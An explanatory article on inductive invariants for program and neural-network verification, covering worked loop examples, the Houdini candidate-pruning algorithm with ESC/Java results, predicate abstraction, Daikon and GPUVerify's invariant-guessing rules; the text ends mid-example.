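# Automated discovery of provable invariants of programs and neural networks

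## What an invariant is, for a program and for a neural network

An invariant is a statement that holds in every state that a system can reach. Computer scientists use invariants to prove that programs are safe. If "the index is smaller than the length of the array" is an invariant of a program, then no run of that program reads past the end of the array. Testing cannot guarantee this, because a test covers one run and a program with a loop may have infinitely many. Finding the right statement is hard. A programmer can write it by hand, but one family of methods replaces this work with guessing. A tool generates many formulas, uses a prover (any program that tries to establish a formula) to find which of them hold, and discards the others. Researchers have since applied the idea to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from learned numbers rather than written instructions.

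### Transition systems and inductive proof

A state is an assignment of a value to every variable of a system. A transition system consists of the variables, a condition *Init* that picks out the possible initial states, and a condition *Next* that fixes which states can follow which. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) gives a small example, a counter with one integer variable s that cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3. *Init* is s = 0, and *Next* sets s to 0 if s is 3 and adds 1 otherwise. A state is reachable if the system can arrive at it by starting in an initial state and following *Next*. The formula "0 ≤ s ≤ 3" holds in all four of the counter's reachable states, so it is an invariant, and so is the weaker "s ≥ 0".

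A program with a loop is a transition system as well: its variables make up the state, and one pass through the loop body is one step. For most programs nobody can list the reachable states, because there are too many or infinitely many of them. The proof then goes by induction. Suppose we want to show that a property *Safe* holds in every reachable state. We look for a formula I that meets three conditions, which Shoham (2018), in *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants*, calls initiation, consecution and safety:

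- Initiation: *Init* ⇒ I. Every initial state satisfies I.
- Consecution: I ∧ *Next* ⇒ I′. If I holds and the system takes one step, I holds afterwards (I′ is I with the new values of the variables put in).
- Safety: I ⇒ *Safe*.

A formula I that satisfies both initiation and consecution is an inductive invariant. By induction, it holds in every state the system can reach. Safety means that I implies the property we want to prove, so that property also holds in every reachable state. This approach is useful because the prover only has to reason about a single step, even if the system runs forever.

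Consecution must hold for every state that satisfies I, including states that the system never reaches. A statement can therefore be true in all reachable states and still fail this condition. Much of the work in this field goes into getting around this problem.

### A worked example

Betts, Chong and colleagues (2016), in *Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation*, illustrate the catch with this loop:

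```
i := 0
j := 0
while i < 100:
    i := i + 1
    j := j + 2
```

The aim is to prove that j = 200 when the loop ends. Take the statement "j ≤ 200". It is an invariant, since the loop runs exactly 100 times and adds 2 each time. Initiation is no trouble: 0 ≤ 200. Consecution requires

j ≤ 200 ∧ i < 100 ⇒ j + 2 ≤ 200,

and this is false. Put i = 0 and j = 200. Both assumptions hold, and after one pass j is 202. The program never gets into that state, but "j ≤ 200" does not exclude it, and a prover that may assume only "j ≤ 200" has to reject the statement.

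Now take "j = 2i". Initially 0 = 2 · 0. If j = 2i holds before a pass, the new value of j is j + 2 = 2i + 2 = 2(i + 1), which is twice the new value of i. So "j = 2i" is inductive by itself. Put the two statements together and the arithmetic for "j ≤ 200" goes through:

- i < 100 and i is an integer, so i ≤ 99;
- j = 2i, so j ≤ 198;
- hence j + 2 ≤ 200.

When the loop ends, i is at least 100, so j = 2i implies j ≥ 200. The other statement implies j ≤ 200, so j = 200. Proving this requires both statements. With only "j = 2i", for instance, the state i = 150, j = 300 remains possible.

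Each of the two formulas is a candidate until the prover settles it. "j = 2i" is a supporting candidate because another true candidate, "j ≤ 200", has no inductive proof without it. A tool that guessed "j ≤ 200" but not "j = 2i" would discard a true statement.

The missing support can also be a bound on a single variable. Donaldson's lecture slides *Invariant Generation Using Houdini* give a loop that starts with x = 1 and repeatedly replaces x by 1 − x. The variable alternates between 1 and 0, so "x ≥ 0" is an invariant. It is not inductive, because x = 100,000 satisfies it but the next value, −99,999, does not. Adding "x ≤ 1" makes the proof work, because 1 − x lies between 0 and 1 whenever x does.

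### Feed-forward networks and the question put to a verifier

A feed-forward neural network is a function from a list of numbers to a list of numbers, which it computes in layers. Each layer takes the output z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ of the layer before and produces

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = σ(W⁽ⁱ⁾ z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾),

where training has fixed the weights W⁽ⁱ⁾ and the biases b⁽ⁱ⁾, and σ is an activation function applied to each number separately. The networks here mostly use ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The output layer usually omits it.

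Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, work with a network small enough to calculate by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, two outputs and no biases:

- first hidden layer: a₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), a₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂);
- second hidden layer: b₁ = ReLU(0.5a₁ − 0.2a₂), b₂ = ReLU(−0.5a₁ + 0.1a₂);
- output: y₁ = b₁ − b₂, y₂ = −b₁ + b₂.

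The input (1, −1) gives (2, 0) in the first hidden layer, (1, 0) in the second, and (1, −1) at the output. The network assigns an input to the class with the larger output, which here is class 1.

A network verifier is a prover specialised in one kind of question about such functions. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, write this verification query as a triple ⟨P, N, Q⟩: a condition P on the input, a network N and a condition Q on the output. The verifier checks whether some input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). By convention, Q describes unwanted outputs, so any such input is a counterexample. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the network has the desired property. For the small network, let P allow any input with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and let Q be y₁ ≤ y₂, meaning that the network fails to choose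 class 1. The query is satisfiable because the input (0, 1) gives the output (−0.1, 0.1).

The field has standardised this format. Each problem in the annual competition for network verifiers consists of a network, conditions on its input and output, and a time limit, and a tool proves the property by showing that no counterexample exists (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the current query language, which also allows several networks, or several copies of the same network, in one query. Each query has a fixed number of copies, so it cannot directly express "after any number of steps".

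### Three things that "invariant of a network" can mean

A feed-forward network has no loop. Its layers transform the input once, so there is no next state and the definition of an invariant does not apply. Researchers still speak of invariants of networks, and they mean one of three things.

**A contract for a single pass.** A contract is a statement that every input meeting a precondition gives an output meeting a postcondition. The term comes from ordinary programming, where Donaldson counts preconditions and postconditions among the invariants of a procedure. The precondition must hold at every entry and the postcondition at every exit. Gopinath and colleagues use the term for neural networks. Their small network satisfies the contract "if x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then y₁ > y₂". Under the precondition, a₁ = x₁ − x₂ and a₂ = 0, so b₁ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive, and b₂ = 0. Therefore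 y₁ is positive and y₂ is negative. This argument uses no induction, and one verification query can check the contract.

**An inductive invariant over the memory of a recurrent network.** A recurrent network processes a sequence of inputs and stores some values from one input to the next. This makes it a transition system, whose state includes the stored values and the current time step t. Jacoby and colleagues give a toy case with a single stored value m, initially 0. At each step the network computes max(0, m + x) from the input x, outputs the result and stores it as the new m. Suppose every input lies between −3 and 3, and we want to show that the output stays below 16 for the first five steps. The statement "m ≤ 15" is true over those steps but, like "j ≤ 200", is not inductive, because an input of 3 takes m from 15 to 18. The bound has to grow with time. "m ≤ 3(t − 1)" holds at t = 1,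 where m is 0, and still holds after each step, because a step adds at most 3 to m and exactly 1 to t. The output at step t is therefore at most 3t, which is 15 at the fifth step.

An inductive invariant can also describe a system that a neural network controls. The network is feed-forward, and the loop lies outside it: the network maps the current state to an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. Zhou and Tripakis rebuild their counter with a network that computes a number a from s and an environment that resets s to 0 if a ≥ 0 and adds 1 to it otherwise. The statement "0 ≤ s ≤ 3" is then inductive exactly when the network's output for s = 3 is not negative, because either action keeps s in range at 0, 1 and 2, but only the reset does at 3.

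That condition on the output at s = 3 is itself a contract for a single pass. The two notions often work together this way, but they are not interchangeable. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, points out that a tool that verifies a network in isolation cannot establish that the controlled system stays safe over time. Proving that requires combining the contract with an inductive argument.

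Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, prove such a result for a car that drives along a straight road in a crosswind. Write p for the car's distance from the centre line, v for its sideways velocity, w for the wind speed and r for the latest sensor reading, and mark the values after a step with a prime. In each step the wind shifts by at most 1, the car moves to p′ = p + v + w′, and the sensor returns a reading r′ that differs from p′ by at most 0.25. The network maps r′ and r to a number c, and v′ = v + c. The contract on the network is:

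if |r′| ≤ 3.25 and |r| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2r′ − r| < 1.25.

One inductive invariant that completes the proof is that |p + v + w| < 2, |p| < 3, and r lies within 0.25 of p. A car that starts at rest on the centre line, with no wind and a sensor reading of zero, satisfies it. Suppose the invariant holds before a step. The wind shifts by at most 1, so |p′| = |p + v + w′| < 3. Both sensor readings are therefore smaller than 3.25 in size, and the contract applies. This contract, an inequality about a single pass, is the only fact about the network that the proof uses. Since v + w′ = p′ − p, the new sum p′ + v′ + w′ equals 2p′ − p + c. By the contract, c is within 1.25 of r − 2r′, so the sum is within 1.25 of (r − p) − 2(r′ − p′), which the sensor errors limit to 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 in size. The new sum is thus below 2 in size, so the invariant still holds after the step, and the car stays within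 3 units of the centre line for as long as it drives.

### Why methods restrict the formulas

Once someone has supplied the formulas, checking them takes only arithmetic, at least in cases as small as these. Finding them is harder, and no algorithm can always do it. An algorithm that returned a sufficient invariant for every safe system, and reported that there was none whenever the system was unsafe, would decide whether a system can ever reach a bad state, which is undecidable in general. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows that this holds even when the environment only copies the network's output into the next state. A ReLU network can carry out one step of a machine with two counters, the loop supplies the remaining steps, and whether such a machine ever halts is undecidable. The loop is needed for this result. *Iterated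 Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies ReLU networks with at most four neurons in each hidden layer, where reachability is decidable for a single pass, though possibly very slow to decide, but undecidable when the network can be applied any number of times.

Shoham proves that even if we search only for simple formulas, such as linear ones over the integers, it is still undecidable whether a system has a sufficient invariant of that kind, and some safe programs have none. Her example takes a positive integer x, computes y₁ = x² by repeated addition in one loop and y₂ = 2x² in a second loop, and asserts at the end that y₂ = 2y₁. The assertion is always true. However, a linear formula splits into finitely many cases, and each case that covers two states also covers any whole-number state midway between them. Since x has infinitely many even values, some case must cover the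 states that two of them produce at the end of the first loop. If these are x = 2 with y₁ = 4 and x = 4 with y₁ = 16, the formula also covers x = 3 with y₁ = 10, which the program never reaches. Starting from that state, the second loop adds 3 six times and ends with y₂ = 18, but the assertion holds only if y₂ = 20. The same happens for any other pair, so no linear formula can be both inductive and strong enough to prove the assertion.

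Working methods therefore restrict the form of the formulas much further. Jacoby and colleagues use templates, formulas with unknown constants for the method to fill in. For example, setting α to 3 in "m ≤ α(t − 1)" gives "m ≤ 3(t − 1)". Houdini, an algorithm from 2001, starts from a finite list of candidates and removes those the prover cannot establish. Because the list is finite, the search ends as long as the prover answers each time. If nothing useful is left, the system may be unsafe, or the list may have lacked a needed formula, such as "j = 2i".

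## Houdini: removing guesses until the rest can be proved

ESC/Java, the Extended Static Checker for Java, warns programmers about errors that would otherwise appear only when the program runs, such as reading past the end of an array or using a null reference (one that points to no object). It works well when programmers have written down what each method expects and guarantees. Most existing programs contain no such statements, so Houdini guesses them. *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java* (Flanagan and Leino, 2000) describes the algorithm and experience using it at Compaq's Systems Research Center. The conference version appeared in 2001.

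### The problem with unannotated code

ESC/Java checks one method at a time. When a method calls another, the checker does not look into the code of the second method. It relies on annotations, which are specially formatted comments that state preconditions, postconditions and object invariants (properties that every object of a class has whenever a method starts or ends). Without annotations ESC/Java has to allow for any input, so it warns about code that is perfectly safe. Take this method, which returns the first character of a text:

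```
char getFirstChar(String t) { return t.charAt(0); }
```

ESC/Java warns that t may be null, even if the program never passes null to the method. The annotation `requires t != null` removes the warning, and ESC/Java checks the condition at every call instead.

Flanagan, Leino and colleagues (2002) report in *Extended Static Checking for Java* that two programs needed between 40 and 100 of these annotations per thousand lines, and that a programmer could annotate 300 to 600 lines of existing code in an hour. According to Flanagan and Leino, programmers' reluctance to write annotations was the main obstacle to the adoption of ESC/Java.

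Houdini's developers had already built two other tools to help with annotation. One added annotations step by step, choosing each to suppress a warning. It could not suggest enough, and some were wrong, which caused further mistakes elsewhere. The other analysed the whole program to find variables that are never null, but it could not produce the inequalities needed to check array bounds. Houdini starts with far too many annotations and removes those that cannot be proved.

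### The algorithm

1. Generate a finite set of candidate annotations from the text of the program, and insert all of them.
2. Run ESC/Java on the annotated program. Ignore its warnings about run-time errors and collect its warnings about annotations that may not hold.
3. Delete the candidates that these warnings concern. They are the refuted candidates: ESC/Java failed to prove them, whether or not they are false.
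4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a run refutes nothing. This is the fixpoint.
5. Run ESC/Java once more and show the user the warnings about run-time errors that remain.

One run is not enough because ESC/Java assumes each candidate while trying to prove the others. Deleting a candidate may therefore invalidate proofs that relied on it.

Suppose a method `initial(String s)` only passes s to `getFirstChar`, whose parameter is t, and Houdini has guessed both "s is not null" and "t is not null". Suppose also that another part of the program calls `initial` with a reference that may be null. In the first run, ESC/Java refutes the guess about s because of that call. It still assumes that s is not null when it checks `initial`, so it does not refute the guess about t. In the second run, ESC/Java can no longer assume this, so it refutes the guess about t as well. The user then sees a warning about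 `getFirstChar`, although the cause is two calls away.

Users reading such warnings kept asking why Houdini had not inferred some obvious annotation. Flanagan and Leino's interface therefore shows the deleted candidates in grey, each linked to the line where ESC/Java refuted it, and they came to consider this the interface's most important feature. A later tool, *ExplainHoudini*, explains each deletion in terms of the other candidates, for programs with thousands of procedures and long chains of calls.

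### A run with seven candidates

The 2001 tool guessed annotations for methods and objects, not for loops. The algorithm is the same for both, however, and a loop is easier to follow by hand. Donaldson and Betts and colleagues both use this one, which cycles the values 1, 2 and 3 through three variables:

```
x := 1; y := 2; z := 3
i := 0
while i < 10000:
    temp := x; x := y; y := z; z := temp
    i := i + 1
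```

The seven candidates are i = 0, i ≠ 0, i ≥ 0, i > 0, i < 10000, i ≤ 10000 and x ≠ y. In each round the prover checks whether each remaining candidate holds when the loop is first reached (initiation) and whether one pass through the loop preserves it (consecution). When checking consecution, it may assume all the remaining candidates.

| Round | Candidates at the start of the round | Removed |
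|---|---|---|
| 1 | i = 0, i ≠ 0, i ≥ 0, i > 0, i < 10000, i ≤ 10000, x ≠ y | i ≠ 0, i > 0 |
| 2 | i = 0, i ≥ 0, i < 10000, i ≤ 10000, x ≠ y | i = 0, x ≠ y |
| 3 | i ≥ 0, i < 10000, i ≤ 10000 | i < 10000 |
| 4 | i ≥ 0, i ≤ 10000 | none |

In round 1, i starts at 0, so "i ≠ 0" and "i > 0" fail initiation. Consecution removes nothing yet because the prover assumes both i = 0 and i ≠ 0, and everything follows from a contradiction.

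In round 2 the contradiction is gone. A pass takes i from 0 to 1, so "i = 0" fails. The candidate "x ≠ y" also fails. The program never reaches the state i = 0, x = 1, y = 2, z = 2, but that state satisfies all five candidates, and one pass from it makes x and y both 2. The candidate "i < 10000" survives this round because the prover still assumes i = 0, so the new value of i can only be 1.

Without that assumption in round 3, i may be 9999 before an iteration and 10000 after it, so Houdini removes "i < 10000" but keeps "i ≤ 10000". In round 4, both remaining candidates hold. Adding 1 keeps i at or above 0, and the loop body runs only when i is below 10000, so i is at most 10000 afterwards. Houdini returns 0 ≤ i ≤ 10000. It has removed "x ≠ y", which is true in every reachable state, because proving it also required "x ≠ z" and "y ≠ z", which were not among the candidates.

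### Why it stops, and why the answer is the best available

Every round except the last removes at least one candidate, so n candidates take at most n + 1 rounds. *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines* (2017) gives this bound. Any of the 2ⁿ subsets of the candidates might be the answer, so Houdini searches an exponentially large space in a linear number of rounds.

It might seem that a careless deletion early on could spoil the result. It cannot, and the proof has three steps, which Donaldson sketches. Call a set of candidates inductive if the conjunction of its members is an inductive invariant. (The empty set counts: its conjunction is the formula "true".)

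**The union of two inductive sets is inductive.** Let A and B be inductive. Every initial state satisfies all of A and all of B, so it satisfies A ∪ B. If a state satisfies A ∪ B, it satisfies both A and B, so every state the system can reach from it in one step also satisfies both, and therefore satisfies A ∪ B.

The set of candidates has only finitely many subsets, so we can take the union D of all the inductive ones. D is itself inductive and contains every other inductive subset, so it is the unique largest one.

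**Houdini never removes a member of D.** The current set S starts with every candidate, so it contains D. Suppose S still contains D at the beginning of some round, and let d be a member of D. Initiation holds for d because D is inductive. Consecution also holds, because the prover may assume everything in S, including all of D, and the members of D alone guarantee that d holds after the step. So d passes both checks and stays in S.

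**Nothing outside D remains at the end.** At the fixpoint, every member of S passes both checks assuming S, so S is inductive. D contains every inductive set, so it contains S. S also contains D, so the two are equal.

A tool therefore arrives at the same set regardless of the order in which it removes refuted candidates, and whether it removes them one at a time or all together.

The proof assumes a prover that can establish every true implication, but real provers sometimes fail. With such a prover, Houdini finds the largest set of guesses that the prover can establish, provided that adding assumptions never makes it fail on something it could already prove. Nimmer and Ernst (2001), in *Invariant Inference for Static Checking*, list this proviso among the conditions for the loop to be correct.

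The theorem also implies that if Houdini returns a set D that does not imply the property *Safe*, no other inductive set of these candidates implies it either. Any such set A is contained in D, so D implies A, and if A implied *Safe*, D would too. Trying other subsets therefore won't produce an inductive proof. A set that is not inductive can still imply *Safe*. If *Safe* is "x ≠ y" in the example above, the candidate "x ≠ y" trivially implies it and is true, but induction cannot establish it from this list.

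*Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (2023) uses a version of Houdini that reports failure when the remaining guesses are inductive but too weak to prove the property. *Induction Duality* pairs the search for a proof with a search for a refutation, so that progress in one search rules out possibilities in the other.

*Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (2015) identifies Houdini with the classical algorithm for learning a conjunction from examples, which gives another explanation of why the procedure works. The learner starts with the conjunction of all the predicates, the strongest possible guess, and drops a predicate only when an example that the formula must cover violates it. In Houdini, the prover supplies these examples, which are either initial states or states reachable in one step from a state that satisfies the current formula.

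### What Houdini guessed in Java programs

The theorem does not guarantee that the candidates are useful. Flanagan and Leino chose theirs after inspecting programs that people had annotated by hand. For each integer field of a class, Houdini guesses all six comparisons (<, ≤, =, ≠, ≥, >) with the fields declared before it and with the constants −1, 0, 1 and the fixed sizes of arrays in the program. For a reference, it guesses "not null". For an array, it also guesses that no entry is null, and that no entry before a certain position is null, which suits a stack stored in the first part of an array. It makes similar guesses about the arguments and results of methods.

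Many of these guesses contradict one another, such as "f < 0" and "f ≥ 0". This is harmless because a newly constructed object cannot satisfy both, so ESC/Java refutes at least one when it checks the constructor.

Houdini guesses the precondition "false" for every method except the program's entry point. A call from code that the program can reach refutes the guess, since "false" can never hold there. If the guess survives, the program never calls the method, so Houdini finds dead code as a by-product. If two methods call each other and nothing else calls either of them, both keep the guess, because ESC/Java assumes "false" while checking each call. This is correct because the program can never reach either method.

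Libraries need different treatment, since their source code may be missing or too large to analyse. Houdini can make pessimistic assumptions, for instance that any reference returned by a library method may be null, which produces many false alarms. It can instead assume optimistically that references are not null and integer results are not negative, but some of these assumptions will be wrong, and Houdini may then miss real errors. ESC/Java never checks the library's code, so it would never refute contradictory guesses. If Houdini guessed both that a method's result is below 0 and that it is at least 0, ESC/Java would conclude that the method never returns and would skip all the code after the call. Houdini therefore guesses only mutually consistent statements about libraries.

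### Results on four programs

Flanagan and Leino tried Houdini on four programs that people had already tested and used. The table shows how many checks ESC/Java performed and how many it could not verify. For the three smaller programs, they had annotated some of the libraries by hand. For Cobalt, a proprietary program, they compared the pessimistic and optimistic assumptions.

| Program | Lines of code | Checks | Warnings before Houdini | Warnings after Houdini |
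|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java2Html | 500 | 184 | 56 | 11 |
| WebSampler | 2,000 | 752 | 252 | 41 |
| PachyClient | 11,000 | 3,492 | 1,250 | 545 |
| Cobalt, pessimistic | 36,000 | 12,126 | 3,679 | 2,037 |
| Cobalt, optimistic | 36,000 | 21,511 | 3,615 | 774 |

The reduction in warnings ranges from less than half on Cobalt with pessimistic assumptions to more than four fifths on WebSampler. Optimistic assumptions left Cobalt with well under half as many warnings as pessimistic ones, even though ESC/Java made more checks because it had to verify the guessed library preconditions at each call. Most of the difference came from null-reference warnings, of which 488 remained instead of 1,717. Part of this gain is only apparent, since a false optimistic guess hides errors as well as false alarms.

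Of the 11 warnings that remained on Java2Html, 4 pointed to real errors, such as a crash on any input line longer than 1,024 characters. The other 7 were about type casts, for which Houdini had no way to guess the necessary annotations. The warnings on WebSampler revealed 3 real errors. Flanagan and Leino estimate that a Houdini user can inspect more than a thousand lines of a program per hour, which compares well with annotating it by hand. But on Cobalt, inspecting 100 warnings, none of them about casts, took 9 hours and revealed only 3 errors.

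On Cobalt, Houdini made 25,703 guesses, and 31% survived. More than 21,000 of the guesses were comparisons between whole numbers. Guesses that something was not null survived much more often, at 79%. The overall rate somewhat overstates the method's success, because the survivors include statements that hold in every Java program, such as "the length of this array is at least −1", and statements that follow from other survivors.

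The run took 62 hours. Flanagan and Leino wanted it to finish overnight, in about 16 hours, because users would need to run Houdini repeatedly. After each run, users would look at a false alarm and add by hand the annotation that Houdini had failed to guess. A single added annotation can stop Houdini from removing many others that depend on it. To shorten the runs, Flanagan and Leino had built a prototype that executes the program and records which candidates fail, so that ESC/Java has fewer left to refute.

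Any of the surviving annotations could be false, because ESC/Java is unsound by design. As Flanagan and colleagues explain, it ignores the possibility that a number becomes too large for the computer to store, and it assumes that the programmer's list of the variables a method may change is correct. Its treatment of loops matters more here. By default it follows each loop for one pass and one further test of the loop condition, and treats any execution that would continue beyond that as free of errors. The loop in the worked example runs 10,000 times, so ESC/Java never follows an execution past it and could not refute any postcondition of a method that ended with such a loop. Flanagan and Leino call an annotation "valid" if the checker did not refute it.

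ESC/Java was unsound by design. The alternatives were testing and code review, which also miss errors, and a tool that finds enough bugs is worth running even if it proves nothing. Houdini's algorithm adds no unsoundness of its own, so with a sound prover, everything it returns is an invariant.

### Conjunctions, disjunctions and predicate abstraction

Houdini can only join its candidates with "and". Flanagan and Leino give the example of a method `put` that stores a value at position j of a list with n elements and returns the previous value at that position. If the call adds a new element at the end, there is no previous value to return, so the correct postcondition is "j equals n, or the result is not null". Neither half holds for every call, so Houdini discards both if it guesses them.

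Predicate abstraction is a related method without this restriction. It also starts from a list of formulas, called predicates, but it replaces each system state with a record of which predicates are true in it. The tool starts with the records of the initial states and repeatedly adds every record reachable in one step until it finds no new ones. The invariant is the disjunction of these records, meaning that the state always matches one of them. *Predicate Abstraction with Indexed Predicates* points out that this can give the strongest invariant the predicates can express.

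The x, y, z loop shows the difference. Take nine predicates, which state for each of the three variables that it equals 1, that it equals 2 and that it equals 3. Houdini's first round leaves only x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3, which describe the initial state. One pass makes all three false, so the second round removes them and Houdini is left with nothing. Predicate abstraction finds three records, and with them the invariant

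(x = 1 ∧ y = 2 ∧ z = 3) ∨ (x = 2 ∧ y = 3 ∧ z = 1) ∨ (x = 3 ∧ y = 1 ∧ z = 2).

This is inductive, and it implies x ≠ y, the fact that Houdini lost.

Predicate abstraction can be slow, because n predicates allow up to 2ⁿ records and in the worst case the tool discovers them one at a time. Flanagan and Leino note that allowing only conjunctions reduces the maximum number of rounds from exponential to linear but causes more false alarms. Early predicate abstraction tools made so many calls to a prover that they could handle only a few predicates, though later ones replaced these calls with faster Boolean methods. *Complexity and algorithms for monomial and clausal predicate abstraction* (Lahiri and Qadeer, 2009) shows that, for a broad class of logics, deciding whether some conjunction of the given predicates proves a program correct has no higher worst-case complexity than checking annotations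 that someone has already supplied.

Another option is to keep Houdini and put the "or" inside a candidate. If the three-part formula above were a single guess, Houdini would accept it at once. The hard part is then guessing the formula, since n predicates can form up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ different Boolean combinations, too many to list. *Intra-module Inference* uses a module's specification to guide the search for annotations that contain Boolean connectives, and verified several properties of Windows device drivers without false alarms.

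Both methods are forms of abstract interpretation, a standard framework in which a program analysis runs the program on descriptions of sets of states rather than on single states. In Houdini the descriptions are subsets of the candidates, and the checker works out how one description leads to the next. Flanagan and Leino see an advantage in leaving that step to a prover. Suppose the only candidate is "i ≥ 0" and the body of a loop subtracts 1 from i and then adds 1. An analysis that has to describe the state after every statement using only that candidate must drop it after the subtraction, because i may then be −1. A prover handles the whole body at once and can prove that i ends with the value it started with.

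### Guesses from test runs

Daikon, a tool from the same period, also begins with many guesses, but it tests them instead of trying to prove them. It runs the program on test inputs, records the values of the variables whenever a procedure starts or ends, and fills in about three dozen templates with every suitable combination of variables. It discards any resulting formula that the recorded values violate. Its templates cover more than Houdini's, including some implications and disjunctions.

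Houdini may discard a formula that is true in all reachable states because the remaining candidates are not enough to prove it. Daikon never discards a formula for that reason, but it may keep one that is false in a case the tests did not cover. If we apply Daikon's kind of test to the seven candidates in the worked example, a single run of the loop eliminates i = 0, i ≠ 0, i > 0 and i < 10000, and keeps x ≠ y. The methods combine well because tests can remove most of the false guesses with little computation, and Houdini can then remove those left that cannot be proved with a sound prover.

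Nimmer and Ernst compared the tools in an experiment with 33 experienced programmers, who each had up to an hour per program to annotate two of three small Java programs so that ESC/Java gave no warnings. Some worked unaided, some had Houdini, and some had annotations that Daikon had produced from deliberately poor tests. Nobody finished the hardest program, a queue. On the other two, 33% of attempts without a tool succeeded, compared with 69% of attempts with one. The evidence for this effect is fairly weak (p = 0.07), as one might expect with so few participants, and there was no significant difference between Houdini and Daikon.

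Nimmer and Ernst also found that Houdini's users wrote by hand about half of the method annotations that the tool would have supplied, and some complained that they could not tell what it was doing. This may be due less to the algorithm than to the version tested, which hid all its annotations from the user. Nimmer and Ernst had written that version themselves because the original was not publicly available.

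## GPUVerify: what the set of guesses must contain

Houdini returns the strongest conjunction its candidates allow, so what it can prove depends on which candidates it starts with. Betts and colleagues studied which candidates to include, using GPUVerify, a tool that checks programs for graphics processors (GPUs). They collected 383 GPU programs with loops from nine sources, including sample code from AMD and NVIDIA, wrote rules for guessing the programs' invariants, and measured what each rule contributed.

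### What GPUVerify proves

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. Many threads execute the same kernel at once, each with its own number, which the kernel uses to choose the thread's data. Threads belong to groups, and no thread can pass a statement called a barrier until every thread in its group has reached it.

GPUVerify tries to prove that a GPU program has no data races and no barrier divergence, both of which Chakraborty still lists among the common GPU concurrency bugs in 2025. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and no barrier separates the accesses. Suppose that thread t replaces A[t] with A[t] + A[t + 1], and that A starts as five ones. A ends as 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 if threads 0 to 3 run in that order, but as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 if they run in the opposite order. Barrier divergence occurs when threads in the same group reach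 different barriers, for example because an if-statement sends only the even-numbered threads to one of them.

Both errors involve a pair of threads. *The Design and Implementation of a Verification Technique for GPU Kernels* (Betts, Chong and colleagues, 2014) uses this to turn a kernel with thousands of threads into a sequential program that simulates only two. The program treats whatever the other threads write to shared memory as unknown. It also leaves the two threads' ID numbers unknown, so a proof covers every pair. An SMT solver, a prover for formulas that combine logic with arithmetic, arrays and similar theories, checks the program.

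If the kernel has a loop, so does the sequential program, and the proof needs an inductive invariant. Standard forms of abstract interpretation, such as computing an interval for each variable, did not work well, partly because a GPU thread tends to use memory locations scattered across an array rather than a continuous stretch. GPUVerify therefore guesses candidate invariants and passes them to Houdini.

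### From program text to guesses

Betts and colleagues first ran GPUVerify on the 383 kernels without any invariants. It verified 130, which they call trivial. Typically the loops in these kernels use no shared memory, or only read arrays that the kernel never changes. The other 253 needed invariants. The researchers picked a few of them at random, worked out by hand a minimal set of invariants for each, and looked for patterns that might recur elsewhere. They turned each pattern into a rule, deleted the handwritten invariants that the rule made unnecessary, and repeated the process. This produced 19 rules. (More recent tools ask a language model for the guesses instead.)

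One rule looks for threads that write to an array at regular intervals. In the following loop, B is the number of threads in the group and t is the thread's number, from 0 to B − 1:

```
for (i = 0; i < 4; i++)
    out[i * B + t] = ...
```

If B is 8, thread 0 writes to positions 0, 8, 16 and 24, and thread 1 writes to 1, 9, 17 and 25. The two ranges overlap, so intervals cannot separate the threads. The rule generates this candidate instead:

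every position w that the thread has written in `out` satisfies w mod B = t.

Initiation holds because the thread has not written anything yet. Consecution holds, provided the arithmetic does not overflow, because each pass adds the position i · B + t, which leaves remainder t when divided by B. Two threads in the same group have different values of t, so they never write to the same position.

A related rule covers threads identified by more than one number. NVIDIA's sample kernel for transposing a matrix arranges groups and threads in two-dimensional grids, so four numbers identify a thread. The rule breaks down the expression for the position a thread writes to and guesses how to recover the four numbers from that position. In an 8 × 8 example, thread (1, 1) of group (1, 0) writes to positions 41 and 43. Dividing either position by 8 gives 5, with remainder 1 for 41 and 3 for 43. Dividing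 5 by 4 gives 1 with remainder 1, which are the first coordinates of the group and the thread. Dividing 1 or 3 by 4 gives 0, the group's second coordinate, and both are odd, so the thread's second coordinate is 1. If the thread can be identified from the position alone, no two threads can have written to the same position.

Some rules are much cruder. For a loop whose counter i starts at e, the loop-bound rule guesses both e ≤ i and i ≤ e, without working out whether the loop counts up or down. If it counts up, Houdini keeps the first guess and refutes the second.

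Another rule looks for variables that a loop repeatedly halves or doubles, and guesses

x = 0 ∨ x = 1 ∨ x = 2 ∨ x = 4 ∨ … ∨ x = 2³¹.

The whole disjunction is a single candidate.

### Supporting candidates

The earlier example loop cycles 1, 2 and 3 through x, y and z by moving y into x, z into y and x into z on each pass. Houdini refuted "x ≠ y" because of the unreachable state x = 1, y = 2, z = 2. The candidate "y ≠ z" would exclude that state.

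Adding "y ≠ z" alone does not help. The state x = 1, y = 2, z = 1 satisfies both "x ≠ y" and "y ≠ z", but after one pass y and z are both 1. Houdini would refute "y ≠ z" for this reason, and then refute "x ≠ y" in the next round because its support has gone. The proof needs "x ≠ z" as well. Write x′, y′ and z′ for the values after a pass, so that x′ = y, y′ = z and z′ = x. Then:

- x′ ≠ y′ holds because y ≠ z;
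- y′ ≠ z′ holds because x ≠ z;
- x′ ≠ z′ holds because x ≠ y.

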